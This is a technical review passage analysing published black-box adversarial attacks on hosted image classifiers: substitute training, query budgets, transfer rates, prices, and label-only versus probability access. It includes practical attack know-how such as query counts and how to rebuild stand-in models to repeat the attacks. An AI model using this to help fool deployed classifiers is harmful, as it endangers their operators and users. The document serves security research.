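Papernot and colleagues used σ = 3 and κ = 400 with 100 seeds. Six augmentations require 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 labels, and ten require 800 + 7 × 400 = 3,600. The third doubling adds 400 images, and these settings keep every later batch at that size.

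| Augmentations | Labels, plain method | Labels, with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 9 | 51,200 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,600 |

Papernot and colleagues choose the images at random by reservoir sampling, an algorithm for drawing a fixed number of items, κ, from a list whose length may be unknown. The first κ images fill κ slots, numbered from zero. For each later image, at position i counting from zero, the algorithm draws a random whole number from 0 to i. If the number is below κ, the new image replaces the one in the slot with that number. Every image in a collection of N has the same chance of selection, κ/N. The paper prints this chance as 1/N, which would be right only for κ = 1. In the fourth augmentation, the chance is 400 out of 800, or one half.

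An attacker who holds the whole collection in memory doesn't need reservoir sampling, because drawing κ images at random without repeats has the same effect. With either method, κ can't be larger than the collection when sampling starts, so an attacker who starts with 100 seed images and wants κ = 400 must first double the collection at least twice.

### What the refinements did to agreement

To measure the effect, Papernot and colleagues trained five oracles on 50,000 MNIST images: a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine (which separates classes by the widest possible margin), a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests on single pixels) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar training image). They attacked each with 100 seed images from the MNIST test set and λ = 0.1. The table gives the percentage agreement on the test images.

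| Substitute | Neural network | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, plain | 78.01 | 82.17 | 79.68 | 62.75 | 81.83 |
| Network, alternating step | 89.28 | 89.16 | 83.79 | 61.10 | 85.67 |
| Network, alternating step and sampling | 82.90 | 83.33 | 77.22 | 48.62 | 82.46 |
| Logistic regression, plain | 64.93 | 72.00 | 71.56 | 38.44 | 70.74 |
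| Logistic regression, alternating step | 69.20 | 84.01 | 82.19 | 34.14 | 71.02 |
| Logistic regression, alternating step and sampling | 67.85 | 78.94 | 79.20 | 41.93 | 70.92 |

The alternating step raised agreement in eight of the ten pairings, with a gain of 11 points when one neural network copied another. That pairing was favourable because the substitute had the same architecture as the oracle. Agreement fell in the other two pairings, both of which had a decision tree as the oracle.

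Adding the sampling then lowered agreement in nine of the ten pairings. Papernot and colleagues write that substitutes with both refinements are still better than plain ones, which is true of every logistic regression in the table but not of every network. The network with both refinements was 2.5 points below the plain one against the support vector machine and 14 points below it against the decision tree. The table gives a single figure for each pairing and no measure of spread, so differences of a point or two mean little.

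The rows compare substitutes after equal numbers of rounds, not equal numbers of labels. Papernot and colleagues compare 3,600 labels with sampling to 102,400 without, but those are the totals for ten augmentations. The table is for ρ = 9, where the formulas give 3,200 and 51,200. Sampling greatly reduces the number of labels on either count, and in the table it also gives higher agreement with the oracle, 82.90% of images after about 3,200 labels compared with 78.01% after 51,200.

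It is less clear how much the sampling contributes to that favorable trade-off. An attacker could keep the alternating step, skip the sampling and stop after five ordinary doublings, which also uses exactly 3,200 labels. The sampled version retrains the substitute after every 400 new images, so its gradients are more up to date when it picks the next ones, while the doubling version adds its last 1,600 images at once. The table doesn't include this comparison, but someone with a local oracle could run it in an afternoon.

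Logistic regression substitutes usually copied less faithfully than networks, but they took less computation to train and stopped improving sooner. In May 2016, Papernot and colleagues reported that improvement levelled off after four augmentations, or 1,600 labels. In the 2017 conference version, they reported that it levelled off after three, or 800 labels. Beyond that point, extra labels do little to improve a plain logistic regression.

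Support vector machines were poor substitutes for any model except another support vector machine. They matched a support vector machine on 79.80% of images but a neural network on only 11.98%, which is close to guessing with ten classes. They also needed their own augmentation rule, which steps at right angles to the model's boundary, and neither refinement helped them.

Decision trees were the hardest oracle to copy, and no substitute matched the tree on more than 62.75% of images. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the cause is the tree's lack of a usable gradient. This can't fully explain it, because the nearest-neighbour classifier has no gradient either and the substitute networks matched it on 82% to 86% of images. A tree's label depends on whether a few individual pixels fall above or below fixed thresholds, and a smooth model trained on a few thousand images may have trouble finding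 those thresholds. The tree was still vulnerable despite the poor agreement. In the separate transfer tests, it mislabelled most of the adversarial images made using a logistic regression, although that model had been trained on the full training set and not on the tree's labels.

### Checking a quoted budget

Checking a quoted query budget requires the number of seeds and the number of training runs after the first, since each of those runs needs one more labelled augmentation. It also requires knowing whether the oracle labelled the seeds and whether the code requests any label twice. The Amazon and Google attacks both used 100 seeds, and the formulas give their published budgets of 800, 2,000 and 6,400 queries.

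Papernot and colleagues report a budget of 6,400 labels for the best-known result of the 2016 attacks, the 84.24% transfer rate against MetaMind, and derive it as 100 × 2^6. But the substitute that reached 84.24% started from 150 MNIST test images, for which the same formula gives 150 × 2^6 = 9,600. The substitute that started from 100 seeds, which the researchers drew by hand, had a transfer rate of 78.72%. They seem to have attached the budget of one experiment to the result of the other.

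A second possible reading gives lower counts. The attack ran for six substitute training epochs, and the printed algorithm labels its last batch at the start of the sixth, after only five augmentations. This requires 4,800 labels for 150 seeds and 3,200 for 100 seeds. However, the reported accuracies support the higher count, based on six augmentations, because there are seven values for each substitute, numbered 0 to 6. The value at 0 is 24.86% for the MNIST seeds, well above the 10% or so expected from an untrained network, so this substitute had presumably already been trained on its seeds. Seven training runs need six labelled augmentations, so 9,600 labels is the best estimate for the 84.24% result. No reading gives 6,400 with 150 seeds.

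The correction raises the number of queries by half, from 6,400 to 9,600, which is still just under a fifth of the 50,000 labelled images MetaMind had. The abstract's description of the budget as "an order of magnitude smaller" was already generous for 6,400, which is about an eighth.

The same calculation is less favourable to the attack on traffic signs. Papernot and colleagues trained an oracle on 35,000 photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign and attacked it with substitutes trained from 500 or 1,000 seed images over six rounds. If six augmentations were labelled, the larger seed set needed 64,000 labels, nearly twice the size of the oracle's training set. If five were labelled, it needed 32,000, still almost the size of that set. The smaller seed set halves both figures, and its substitute's adversarial images transferred about as well or better. These query counts are hard to reconcile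 with an attacker who can't collect much labelled data, although the attacker needs only a few hundred real photographs.

The tutorial script in CleverHans collects 4,800 images, although its 150 seeds and setting of six "data augmentations" suggest 9,600, because the loop skips the augmentation in the last of its six passes. The oracle labels only 4,650 of these images, since the seeds keep their true digits as labels. A strict label-only attack would need oracle labels for all 4,800.

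### Labels outside the budget

A query budget counts only training queries. To measure each transfer rate, the researchers sent the oracle 10,000 adversarial images, more than twelve times the 800 queries used to train the substitutes with the smallest budget. They report six transfer rates each for Amazon and Google, from two kinds of substitute at three budgets, so measurement took 60,000 queries per service. The CleverHans script tests its oracle on 9,850 clean images and 9,850 adversarial ones, together about four times the number of labels it uses for training.

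A count of the queries an attacker needs can reasonably leave out those used to measure the transfer rate, because an attacker sends each finished image only once, as the attack itself. Someone reproducing the experiment on a hosted model has to pay for these measurements, but can save most of that cost by testing fewer images. A random sample of 400 gives a transfer rate with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points.

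Leaving tuning queries out of the count is harder to justify, because a real attacker would also have to tune. Papernot and colleagues compared architectures, step sizes and perturbation sizes on an oracle they had trained themselves, to avoid burdening the MetaMind service. The published query budgets therefore cover only one run by an attacker who already knows which settings work.

The queries cost little. When Amazon's service launched in April 2015, BigDATAwire (2015) reported a price of $0.10 per 1,000 real-time predictions, plus $0.001 an hour for every 10 MB of memory the model occupied. Amazon's later price list has the same rate, so it very probably applied in 2016. At that rate, 800 labels cost 8 cents, 6,400 cost 64 cents and the 60,000 measurement queries cost $6. An undated Google price list sets a monthly fee of $10 that includes the first 10,000 predictions, so 800, 2,000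 and 6,400 labels all cost the same. Papernot and colleagues also give quotas and the risk of detection as reasons for saving queries, and at these prices those are better reasons than cost.

### Against attacks that query afresh for each image

An attacker can also skip the substitute and query the oracle separately for every image they want to alter. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (2018), Bhagoji, He and colleagues did this by estimating the oracle's gradient from its output probabilities. For each pixel, they sent one copy of the image with that pixel slightly brighter and one with it slightly darker, and used the difference between the two outputs to estimate the gradient for that pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this takes 1,568 queries. They then applied the fast gradient sign method as usual.

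Changing pixels in random groups of eight reduces the number of queries to 196 per image, two for each of 98 groups, but makes the gradient estimate cruder. A stronger version takes 40 small steps and estimates the gradient again before each one, which comes to about 8,000 queries with grouped pixels. At ε = 0.3, against a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy, the attack succeeded on 61.5% of images with grouped pixels (196 queries), 92.9% with pixels changed one at a time (1,568) and 98.4% with 40 steps (about 8,000).

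The substitute has a fixed cost Q, after which every further image is free apart from the query that delivers it. The per-image attack costs q for each image and delivers it with one more query, so the delivery queries cancel. The substitute becomes cheaper once the number of images exceeds Q/q:

| Labels used to train the substitute | Cheaper than 196 queries per image from | Cheaper than 1,568 per image from | Cheaper than 8,000 per image from |
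|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5th image | 1st image | 1st image |
| 2,000 | 11th image | 2nd image | 1st image |
| 6,400 | 33rd image | 5th image | 1st image |
| 9,600 | 49th image | 7th image | 2nd image |
| 102,400 | 523rd image | 66th image | 13th image |

The table counts images attempted. If only successes count, the break-even point depends on both attacks' success rates. A substitute whose transfer rate is half the per-image attack's success rate needs twice as many images before it saves queries. The published rates don't show which attack is stronger for a given number of queries, because they come from different oracles. Amazon's classifier, for example, was a logistic regression with 92.17% accuracy, a much easier target than the convolutional network. On that network, Bhagoji and colleagues found that their full 1,568-query attack clearly outperformed transfer from a second network,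 though they had not trained the second network on the target's labels.

For someone with few images to alter, the per-image attack is the better choice if the service returns probabilities. Bhagoji and colleagues used it on a model for detecting pictures unsuitable for the workplace, hosted by the image recognition company Clarifai. The attack succeeded on 20 of 21 images, using about 200 queries and roughly a minute per image. That is about 4,200 queries in total, fewer than the MetaMind budget for 150 seeds under any interpretation of that budget.

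This attack needs the oracle's probabilities. A slight change to eight pixels nearly always leaves the label the same, so an attacker who sees only labels would measure a difference of zero almost everywhere. Rounding the probabilities coarsely also makes the attack less successful. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded them to two decimal places and left the attack's settings unchanged, no version succeeded on more than 28.0% of images.

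Some per-image attacks also use only labels, but in 2018 they needed far more queries than substitute training. Bhagoji and colleagues cite one by Brendel's group that takes up to 1.2 million queries for a single image. It starts from an image the oracle already misclassifies and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. A substitute trained on 9,600 labels needs 125 times fewer queries than that maximum for the first image. The gap is smaller for an attacker who can accept a more visible change, since they can stop the search early.

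## The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues carried out the whole attack on four classifiers. MetaMind, Amazon and Google each trained and hosted one that reads handwritten digits. The researchers trained the fourth, which recognises traffic signs, on their own machine.

### MetaMind

The researchers signed up for MetaMind as ordinary customers, which let them upload a dataset, start an automated training run and request predictions. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images and, 36 hours later, had a classifier with a reported accuracy of 94.97%. MetaMind measured this on the 10% of images it had kept out of training, so the model learned from about 45,000. The researchers do not report its accuracy on the MNIST test images, which they altered for the attack.

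The researchers could not see or change the training algorithm, architecture or weights of MetaMind's model, but they knew the company sold deep learning, so the target was presumably a neural network. MetaMind returned only a class label for each image they sent. Amazon's service also returned confidence values, which the researchers discarded so that this attack also relied only on labels.

The researchers' first seed set was 150 images from the MNIST test set. MNIST's training and test digits come from the same collection, so these images might help the substitute by resembling the oracle's training data. To check this, the researchers made a second set by drawing 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, ten of each, and converting them to MNIST's 28-by-28 greyscale format.

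From each seed set they trained one substitute with design A, which has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 200 units. The step size was 0.1. After each augmentation they measured accuracy against the true digits, on the 9,850 test images outside the first seed set:

| Number of augmentations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from 150 MNIST seeds | 24.86% | 41.37% | 65.38% | 74.86% | 80.36% | 79.18% | 81.20% |
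| Accuracy from 100 trackpad seeds | 18.70% | 19.89% | 29.79% | 36.87% | 40.64% | 56.95% | 67.00% |

The substitute with MNIST seeds had used 2,400 labels by the fourth augmentation, and the next 7,200 raised its accuracy by less than a percentage point. (These counts assume 9,600 labels in total, not the published 6,400, which fits only the smaller seed set.) The trackpad substitute improved much more slowly at first but gained 26 percentage points in its last two rounds. It was still improving when training stopped, so a seventh augmentation might have narrowed the gap between the two, but it would have required another 6,400 labels.

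At ε = 0.3, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the trackpad substitute. The researchers tried eight perturbation sizes from 0.05 to 0.9, and images made with the first substitute were misclassified more often at every size except 0.2.

The lower figure is better evidence for the attack because this substitute was trained without any MNIST images. It was also a poor copy of the oracle. If the oracle classified about 95% of the test digits correctly and the substitute 67%, they agreed on at most about 72%. Even so, nearly four in five of the adversarial images made with the substitute transferred to the oracle.

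The gap of 5.5 points between the two substitutes is hard to interpret. The trackpad set was smaller than the MNIST set as well as different in origin, so it led to a third fewer labels. Each figure also comes from a single training run. When Juuti and colleagues later repeated the original attack several times, the transfer rate had a standard deviation of about 7 points, so chance alone could produce a gap of this size.

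As ε grew, MetaMind came to label most of the first substitute's adversarial images as 4 or 8, whatever digit they showed. At ε = 0.25, it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. Papernot and colleagues suggest that networks may assign adversarial images to these two classes more easily, or that MetaMind combined several classifiers. They also suggest that the images may resemble 8s because they contain many white pixels.

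The last idea is plausible because most of an MNIST image is blank, and a blank pixel has the value 0, so it can only get brighter. But 0s contain more white than 8s on average, and 4s contain less than most digits, so the amount of white cannot be the whole explanation. Anyone with a local oracle could test the idea by brightening random background pixels and checking whether the oracle labels more of the images as 8.

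This pattern matters to an attacker who wants a particular wrong label. At ε = 0.25, 89% of the altered 3s were labeled as 8s, so at most 11% can have been labeled as other wrong digits.

### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google both trained their classifiers on the same file of MNIST digits, with pixel values cut to eight decimal places. Amazon's classifier labelled 92.17% of the MNIST test images correctly, and Google reported 92% accuracy for its own. Both scores are low for MNIST. The local networks in later repetitions of the attack exceeded 99%.

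Papernot and colleagues trained two types of substitute against each service, a neural network and a logistic regression, at three query budgets. Every substitute started from 100 MNIST test images. The substitutes with 800 and 6,400 labels used the plain method, with three and six augmentations respectively. Those with 2,000 labels used six augmentations with the alternating step and the sampling described in the previous section. The table gives the share of adversarial images that each service misclassified at ε = 0.3.

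| Labels used | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (both refinements) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The figures people usually quote, 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, are for logistic regression substitutes trained with 800 labels. A neural network substitute trained with the same number of labels reached 87.44% for Amazon and 84.50% for Google, and an attacker could not have known in advance which type to choose.

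Increasing the number of labels from 800 to 6,400 mainly helped the neural networks, raising their transfer rates by 9 percentage points against Amazon and 13 against Google. The logistic regressions gained 0.2 and 3 points, respectively. Against Amazon, neither labels beyond the first 800 nor the refinements made a noticeable difference to the logistic regression.

Papernot and colleagues present the 2,000-label row as evidence that the refinements save queries and still give better transfer. The transfer rate was higher than with 800 labels in three of the four columns. Compared with 6,400 labels, it was 0.6 to 5.6 points lower in three columns and higher only for the logistic regression against Google. Losing about a point of transfer is worthwhile when the attack uses less than a third of the queries, but the table doesn't show how much the refinements contributed to this result. Measuring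 that would require a substitute trained without the refinements on a similar number of labels, such as the 1,600 that four augmentations use.

Each cell again comes from a single training run. With 10,000 images per rate, the sampling error is less than half a point, but training a second substitute could move the rate much further. In the Google columns, the logistic regression is ahead at 800 and 2,000 labels but behind at 6,400. These results are a weak basis for ranking the substitutes.

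The researchers did not know what type of model either service used when they ran the attacks. They later learned from Amazon's documentation that its model was a multinomial logistic regression, the same type as one of their substitutes, which partly explains the high rates. They never found out what type Google used.

### What the rates count

The researchers applied the fast gradient sign method to all 10,000 MNIST test images, using the finished substitute's gradient for the correct digit. They then sent each altered image to the oracle once. The transfer rate is the share of all 10,000 altered images that the oracle misclassified.

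The total of 10,000 images includes those that failed to fool the substitute. Counting only the images that fooled it would usually give a higher rate for the same attack, so two published rates may not be comparable even at the same ε. The total also includes the 100 or 150 seed images when the seeds came from MNIST, but these can change a rate by at most 1.5 points.

Any wrong label counts as a success for the attack. Random guessing among ten digits is wrong 90% of the time. MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 84.24% of the altered images, slightly better than guessing. Amazon's mislabeled 96.19%, considerably worse than guessing, so the altered images were steering it away from the correct digit rather than just making its answers random.

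The oracles also made mistakes on unaltered digits, and the published rates do not separate these from the errors that the attack caused. If r is the transfer rate and e is the oracle's error rate on clean images, the worst case for the attack is that every image in e still counts as a success after the alteration. Then the share of correctly labelled images that the attack spoiled is

(r − e) / (1 − e)

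and in any other case it is higher. For the headline results this gives:

| Target | Clean error | Published transfer rate | Correctly labelled images that the attack spoiled, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 5.03% | 84.24% | 83.4% |
| Amazon | 7.83% | 96.19% | 95.9% |
| Google | 8% | 88.94% | 88.0% |

The MetaMind row is approximate because its clean error comes from the service's own validation images. Correcting for clean error changes each of the three results by about a point or less, so clean errors do not account for them.

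The researchers do not report how often the services misclassified digits after random changes of the same size. A shift of 0.3 in every pixel is large, and some of the errors might have happened even if the direction of each shift had been random. Someone repeating the attack can easily run this control by shifting each pixel up or down by 0.3 at random and sending the resulting images to the service.

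Papernot and colleagues say that the changes at ε = 0.3 do not affect human recognition, but they report no test with human readers. The claim is reasonable at 0.3, but it can't hold for the largest values of ε they tried, because moving each pixel by up to 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey square. A high transfer rate at ε = 0.5 or more therefore provides little information about the classifier.

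### Traffic signs

Digits are an easy subject, so the researchers also attacked the road-sign classifier from the previous section. Its photographs come from the public German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. They resized each one to 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which gives 3,072 input values, compared with 784 for MNIST. The oracle was a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The researchers set aside 10,000 photographs for testing.

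Three substitutes were trained over six rounds, with λ = 0.1. Substitutes C and D have identical layers, but C started from 1,000 seed photographs and D from 500. Substitute E has an extra fully connected layer and also started from 1,000. C and E reached 71.42% accuracy and D reached 60.12%.

At ε = 0.3, the substitutes misclassified more than 98.98% of the adversarial images crafted from them. The oracle misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of these images, depending on the substitute.

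D's adversarial images transferred at least as well as those of C and E, although D was 11 points less accurate. The researchers conclude that a substitute's accuracy does not correlate strongly with how well its adversarial images transfer. Because C and D share an architecture, the comparison also suggests that doubling the seed set, and with it the number of labels, did not improve transfer here. Both conclusions are based on three substitutes.

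Below ε = 0.3, the traffic-sign images transferred better than MNIST images with the same ε. The researchers attribute this to the traffic-sign images having almost four times as many input values, so that the same ε produces a larger total change.

The two values of ε may not be on the same scale, though. The researchers normalized the photographs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If they applied ε after this step, an ε of 0.3 is 0.3 standard deviations. The standard deviation of values between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so the change would be at most 0.15 on the original scale, half the change made to the digits. The traffic-sign result would then be stronger than it looks, because the oracle failed under a much smaller change. The paper does not specify the scale, so anyone reproducing the experiment should state which one they use.

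The researchers do not report the oracle's accuracy on unaltered photographs, so the published traffic-sign rates cannot be corrected for the errors it makes on those. They illustrate the attack with a stop sign that a network labels as a yield sign, but they altered only the digital image. They write that an attack on a car would mean altering the physical sign, for instance with stickers or paint, which they call conceivable but did not attempt.

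### Changing a few pixels a lot

All these rates come from the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a small amount. On their local MNIST oracle, Papernot and colleagues compared it with the saliency-map method from their 2015 paper, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attacker picks a wrong class t and gives every pixel i a score, calculated on the substitute F:

S(x, t)[i] = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ × |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

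Each pixel's score is the product of how fast the probability of class t rises as the pixel gets brighter and how fast the total probability of the other classes falls. The score is zero if brightening the pixel would lower the probability of t or raise the total for the other classes. The attacker then alters the pixels in order, from the highest score down.

The formula simplifies when the outputs are probabilities. Because they always sum to 1, the total for the other classes falls exactly as fast as the probability of t rises, so the score is the square of ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ where that derivative is positive and 0 elsewhere. If the derivatives for three pixels are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, the scores are 0.16, 0 and 0.01. The attacker brightens the first pixel, then the third, and leaves the second unchanged.

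The method has settings for the share of pixels the attacker may alter and how much each one changes. In the 2015 version, the attacker stopped as soon as the substitute assigned the chosen class. For the transfer tests, the researchers kept altering pixels until they reached the limit, since an image that only just fools the substitute is less likely to fool another model.

When each selected pixel was raised by the full range of 1, altering 56 of the 784 pixels (7.14%) gave an average transfer rate of 14.70% across the nine substitute designs. Altering 224 pixels (28.57%) increased the average to 55.53%. When up to 39.80% of the pixels could be altered, reducing the change per pixel from 1 to 0.7 roughly halved the transfer rate.

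To compare the two methods, the researchers matched the total change, calculated as ε times the share of pixels altered. Changing every pixel by 0.4 therefore counts the same as changing 40% of the pixels by the full range. The methods had similar transfer rates, and which one did better depended on the substitute's design. The fast gradient sign method needed less computation, and the researchers chose between the two based on which kind of change was acceptable.

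The matching probably favours the saliency-map method, because clipping reduces the total change made by the fast gradient sign method. A blank pixel can't get any darker, so a negative step there has no effect once the attacker clips the image. In their transfer tests of May 2016, Papernot and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 and measured an average change of 11.5% of the range, instead of the nominal 25%. If clipping had a similar effect in the comparison, the fast gradient sign images achieved their rates with about half the total change of the saliency-map images.

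The researchers did not test the saliency-map method on any of the hosted classifiers. The main attraction of this method is that the attacker can target a particular class, but their comparison does not measure how often the oracle returns that class, because the transfer rate counts every wrong label.

### How far "real-world" goes

Papernot and colleagues describe the MetaMind test as a "real-world and properly-blinded evaluation". It was blinded in the sense that the companies' software chose the models and the researchers could not see the architecture, the weights or the training procedure. In most earlier experiments, the same people built the target and attacked it with full knowledge of its design.

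The researchers did know the training data, since they had uploaded it. MNIST is a public dataset, and its test set supplied the seeds for the Amazon and Google attacks and the images altered in all three attacks. The researchers had also tuned the perturbation size and step size on a local MNIST classifier. They checked how much this familiarity helped only with the trackpad digits, which they used only against MetaMind. The 78.72% transfer rate in that attack suggests that the help was modest.

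The classifiers also had no users, because the researchers had trained each one in their own account for the experiment. No operator was watching for strange queries or had a reason to reject them. Amazon and Google received the digits as rows of numbers, so each altered pixel arrived exactly as the attacker had computed it, without passing through a camera or an image file. Rounding the pixels to 256 grey levels, as an image file typically does, would hardly matter at ε = 0.3 but could weaken an attack with a much smaller ε.

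The experiments show that if a customer trained a simple digit classifier on one of these services in 2016 and let strangers query it, people who knew roughly what the inputs looked like could attack it.

The researchers told all three companies about the attacks but do not say how the companies responded. They note that the attacks did no damage, because they targeted only the researchers' own models. The companies had no single bug to fix, and when the researchers retrained Google's model on adversarial images, new adversarial images still fooled it.

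### What became of the services

MetaMind's service closed within months of the first preprint. Salesforce announced on 4 April 2016 that it had bought MetaMind. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Salesforce Acquires A.I. Startup MetaMind*, reported that the service would shut down on 4 May for free users and on 4 June for monthly subscribers. MetaMind's founder, Richard Socher, said in a blog post quoted in VentureBeat's *Salesforce buys hot deep learning startup MetaMind* that the company would also delete both groups' data, so the attacked classifier has presumably not survived. The final version of the attack paper still directs readers to MetaMind's website for access.

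Google's Prediction API lasted two years longer. Google gives the shutdown date as 30 April 2018 on the page for one of its client libraries, where it directs users to Cloud Machine Learning Engine. Google Cloud also lists 7 April 2025 as the end of a later service, the legacy AI Platform Prediction, and states that it deleted all models there after that date.

Amazon Machine Learning remains open only to its existing users. According to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, Amazon no longer updates the service and recommends SageMaker AI instead. An existing user might still be able to train the same kind of model and repeat the attack.

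Anyone without access to the original models needs a stand-in. Amazon's model is the easiest to imitate because its type, training data and accuracy are all public. A multinomial logistic regression that labels about 92% of the MNIST test set correctly should behave much like it. For MetaMind, the closest match is a neural network trained on 45,000 MNIST digits to about 95% accuracy, but the original's architecture is unknown. For Google, only the training data and the 92% accuracy are available, so a stand-in could differ from the original in ways that change the transfer rate.

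## What labels alone reveal, and what else the attacker needed

When Papernot and colleagues attacked the model on Amazon, they discarded the probabilities it returned, to keep their assumptions about the attacker realistic.

### Why the researchers assumed labels only

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) argue in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that attackers can get labels more often than probabilities. Assuming that the attacker sees only labels is therefore more realistic, but it also makes the attacker weaker, because a label contains less information about the model. An attack that needs only labels is more general, because it also works when the service returns probabilities, whereas an attack that depends on probabilities fails once the operator stops sending them.

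The assumption suits hosted classifiers in general better than it suits Amazon's, where a real attacker would have used everything the service sent. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, list five levels of access, from least to most informative:

1. the top label
2. the top label and its probability
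3. the top few labels and their probabilities
4. every label and its probability
5. the raw class scores, before softmax turns them into probabilities.

The substitute attack needs only the lowest level.

### What a probability adds

Suppose the oracle is a logistic regression for two-pixel images, which gives class A the probability σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). The attacker knows this formula but not the numbers w₁, w₂ and b. They send three images:

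| Image | Label | Probability p of A | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | A | 0.550 | 0.20 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | A | 0.599 | 0.40 |
| (0.4, 0.7) | A | 0.525 | 0.10 |

The last column inverts σ, so it equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 adds 0.2, so w₁ is 2. Raising the second pixel by 0.1 subtracts 0.1, so w₂ is −1, and b is therefore 0. Three queries recover the whole model if the service returns probabilities, but if it returns only labels, the attacker learns only that all three images lie on the same side of the boundary.

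Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, with 784 input pixels and ten classes. The same algebra would recover it from 785 queries, one per pixel and one for the constant, if the service fed the pixels to the model unchanged and returned probabilities to enough decimal places. Tramèr's group recovered the parameters of models on Amazon by solving equations. The probabilities that Papernot and colleagues discarded may therefore have been enough to copy the model outright, with slightly fewer queries than the 800 in their smallest budget.

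A label that names one of ten digits carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. The 800 labels therefore carried at most 2,660 bits, about a third of a bit for each of the 7,850 weights in a logistic regression of this size. That is far too little to determine the weights precisely. The substitute still reached a transfer rate of 96.19%, so the attacker's images and choice of model must have provided much of the information it needed.

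### Labels against probabilities

Juuti and colleagues measured how much an attacker loses by having only labels. They trained substitutes on 5 to 50 real images per class, without augmentation. Each substitute learned from either the oracle's labels or its full probabilities.

Probabilities raised agreement by 0 to 3 percentage points. They made more difference to the transfer rate, shown here for 50 images per class:

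| Images | Attacker's goal | Transfer rate, labels | Transfer rate, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | any wrong class | 48% | 65% |
| Digits | one chosen class | 16% | 20% |
| Traffic signs | one chosen class | 25% | 35% |

On traffic signs, when any wrong class counted as a success, the attack succeeded 91% of the time with only labels and five images per class. Access to probabilities raised the success rate by at most 4 percentage points.

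The difference probably arises because agreement depends only on which side of the boundary a test image falls, and labels give that directly. An adversarial image also depends on the substitute's gradient, and probabilities show how quickly the oracle's output changes between images. Probabilities helped only with enough images. With five digits per class, the transfer rate to any wrong class was about 20% whether the oracle returned labels or probabilities.

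The attacker in the test knew the oracle's architecture, so transfer rates would probably be lower for a real attacker. The 4-point gain for a chosen digit is small compared with the variation of several points between repeated runs, but the 17-point gain is harder to attribute to chance.

Extra queries can make up for the missing probabilities. In Juuti and colleagues' augmentation experiments, described earlier, the original attack used 102,400 labels, about 200 times as many queries as the attack here with 500 real digits and probabilities. The larger attack had higher transfer rates, both to any wrong class and to a chosen one.

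### What "no knowledge" leaves standing

Papernot and colleagues describe their attacker as having "no knowledge about the model". This is accurate for the model's architecture, weights and training data, but the attack still relies on several other things:

- the format and size of the input
- the meaning of the classes
- a few representative images
- an architecture suited to pictures
- the freedom to send any pixel values.

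Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker needs partial knowledge of the input and output. A service's documentation usually gives the format it accepts, but the service may then resize the image, which could undo the attacker's changes. For example, if the attacker raises one pixel by 0.1 and lowers its neighbour by 0.1, averaging the two into a single pixel cancels both changes. The researchers did not test this, because they sent each oracle images of the same size as the training images they had given it.

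The attacker needs to know what the classes are to collect examples of each. This is a mild assumption for a public classifier because, as Juuti and colleagues point out, clients would have no use for a service whose classes meant nothing to them. The assumption becomes more demanding as the number of classes grows. Papernot and colleagues used five to ten times as many seeds for traffic signs as for digits, though they attribute the increase to the larger images.

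The most important assumption is that the attacker has representative images. Substitutes trained on noise failed, and Juuti and colleagues conclude that real seed images are necessary for high agreement. The hand-drawn seeds used against MetaMind showed that these images need not come from the oracle's training data. Real images also help much more than synthetic ones. With careful training and no augmentation, 100 labelled digits gave 83% agreement and 500 gave 93%. Starting from 100 digits, reaching 95% to 98%, depending on the method, took 102,300 synthetic images. An attacker may find it much harder to collect medical scans or images of factory parts than to draw digits.

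The attacker also needed a suitable architecture for the substitute. The architecture tests showed that knowing the oracle's exact design is useful but not essential, because knowing that the inputs are images is enough to suggest a convolutional network.

The attacker also has to train the substitute well. With the original short training, 100 labelled digits gave only 40% agreement, compared with the 83% above. Juuti and colleagues closed this gap by using cross-validation to choose the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. They trained on four-fifths of the seeds, tested on the rest, and repeated this with a different fifth each time. This takes no extra queries, and the resulting substitutes did at least as well as those trained with the oracle's own settings.

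The substitute attack doesn't really need to send arbitrary pixel values, as Amazon and Google let the researchers do. Its steps are large compared with the rounding in an image file, and it still worked when Wintel, Christ and Brenner sent their queries as image files.

### Searching along the boundary for each image

Later label-only attacks need fewer of these things. The Boundary Attack from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), mentioned earlier for its maximum of 1.2 million queries, uses no substitute. It needs only the image to be altered and the oracle's labels.

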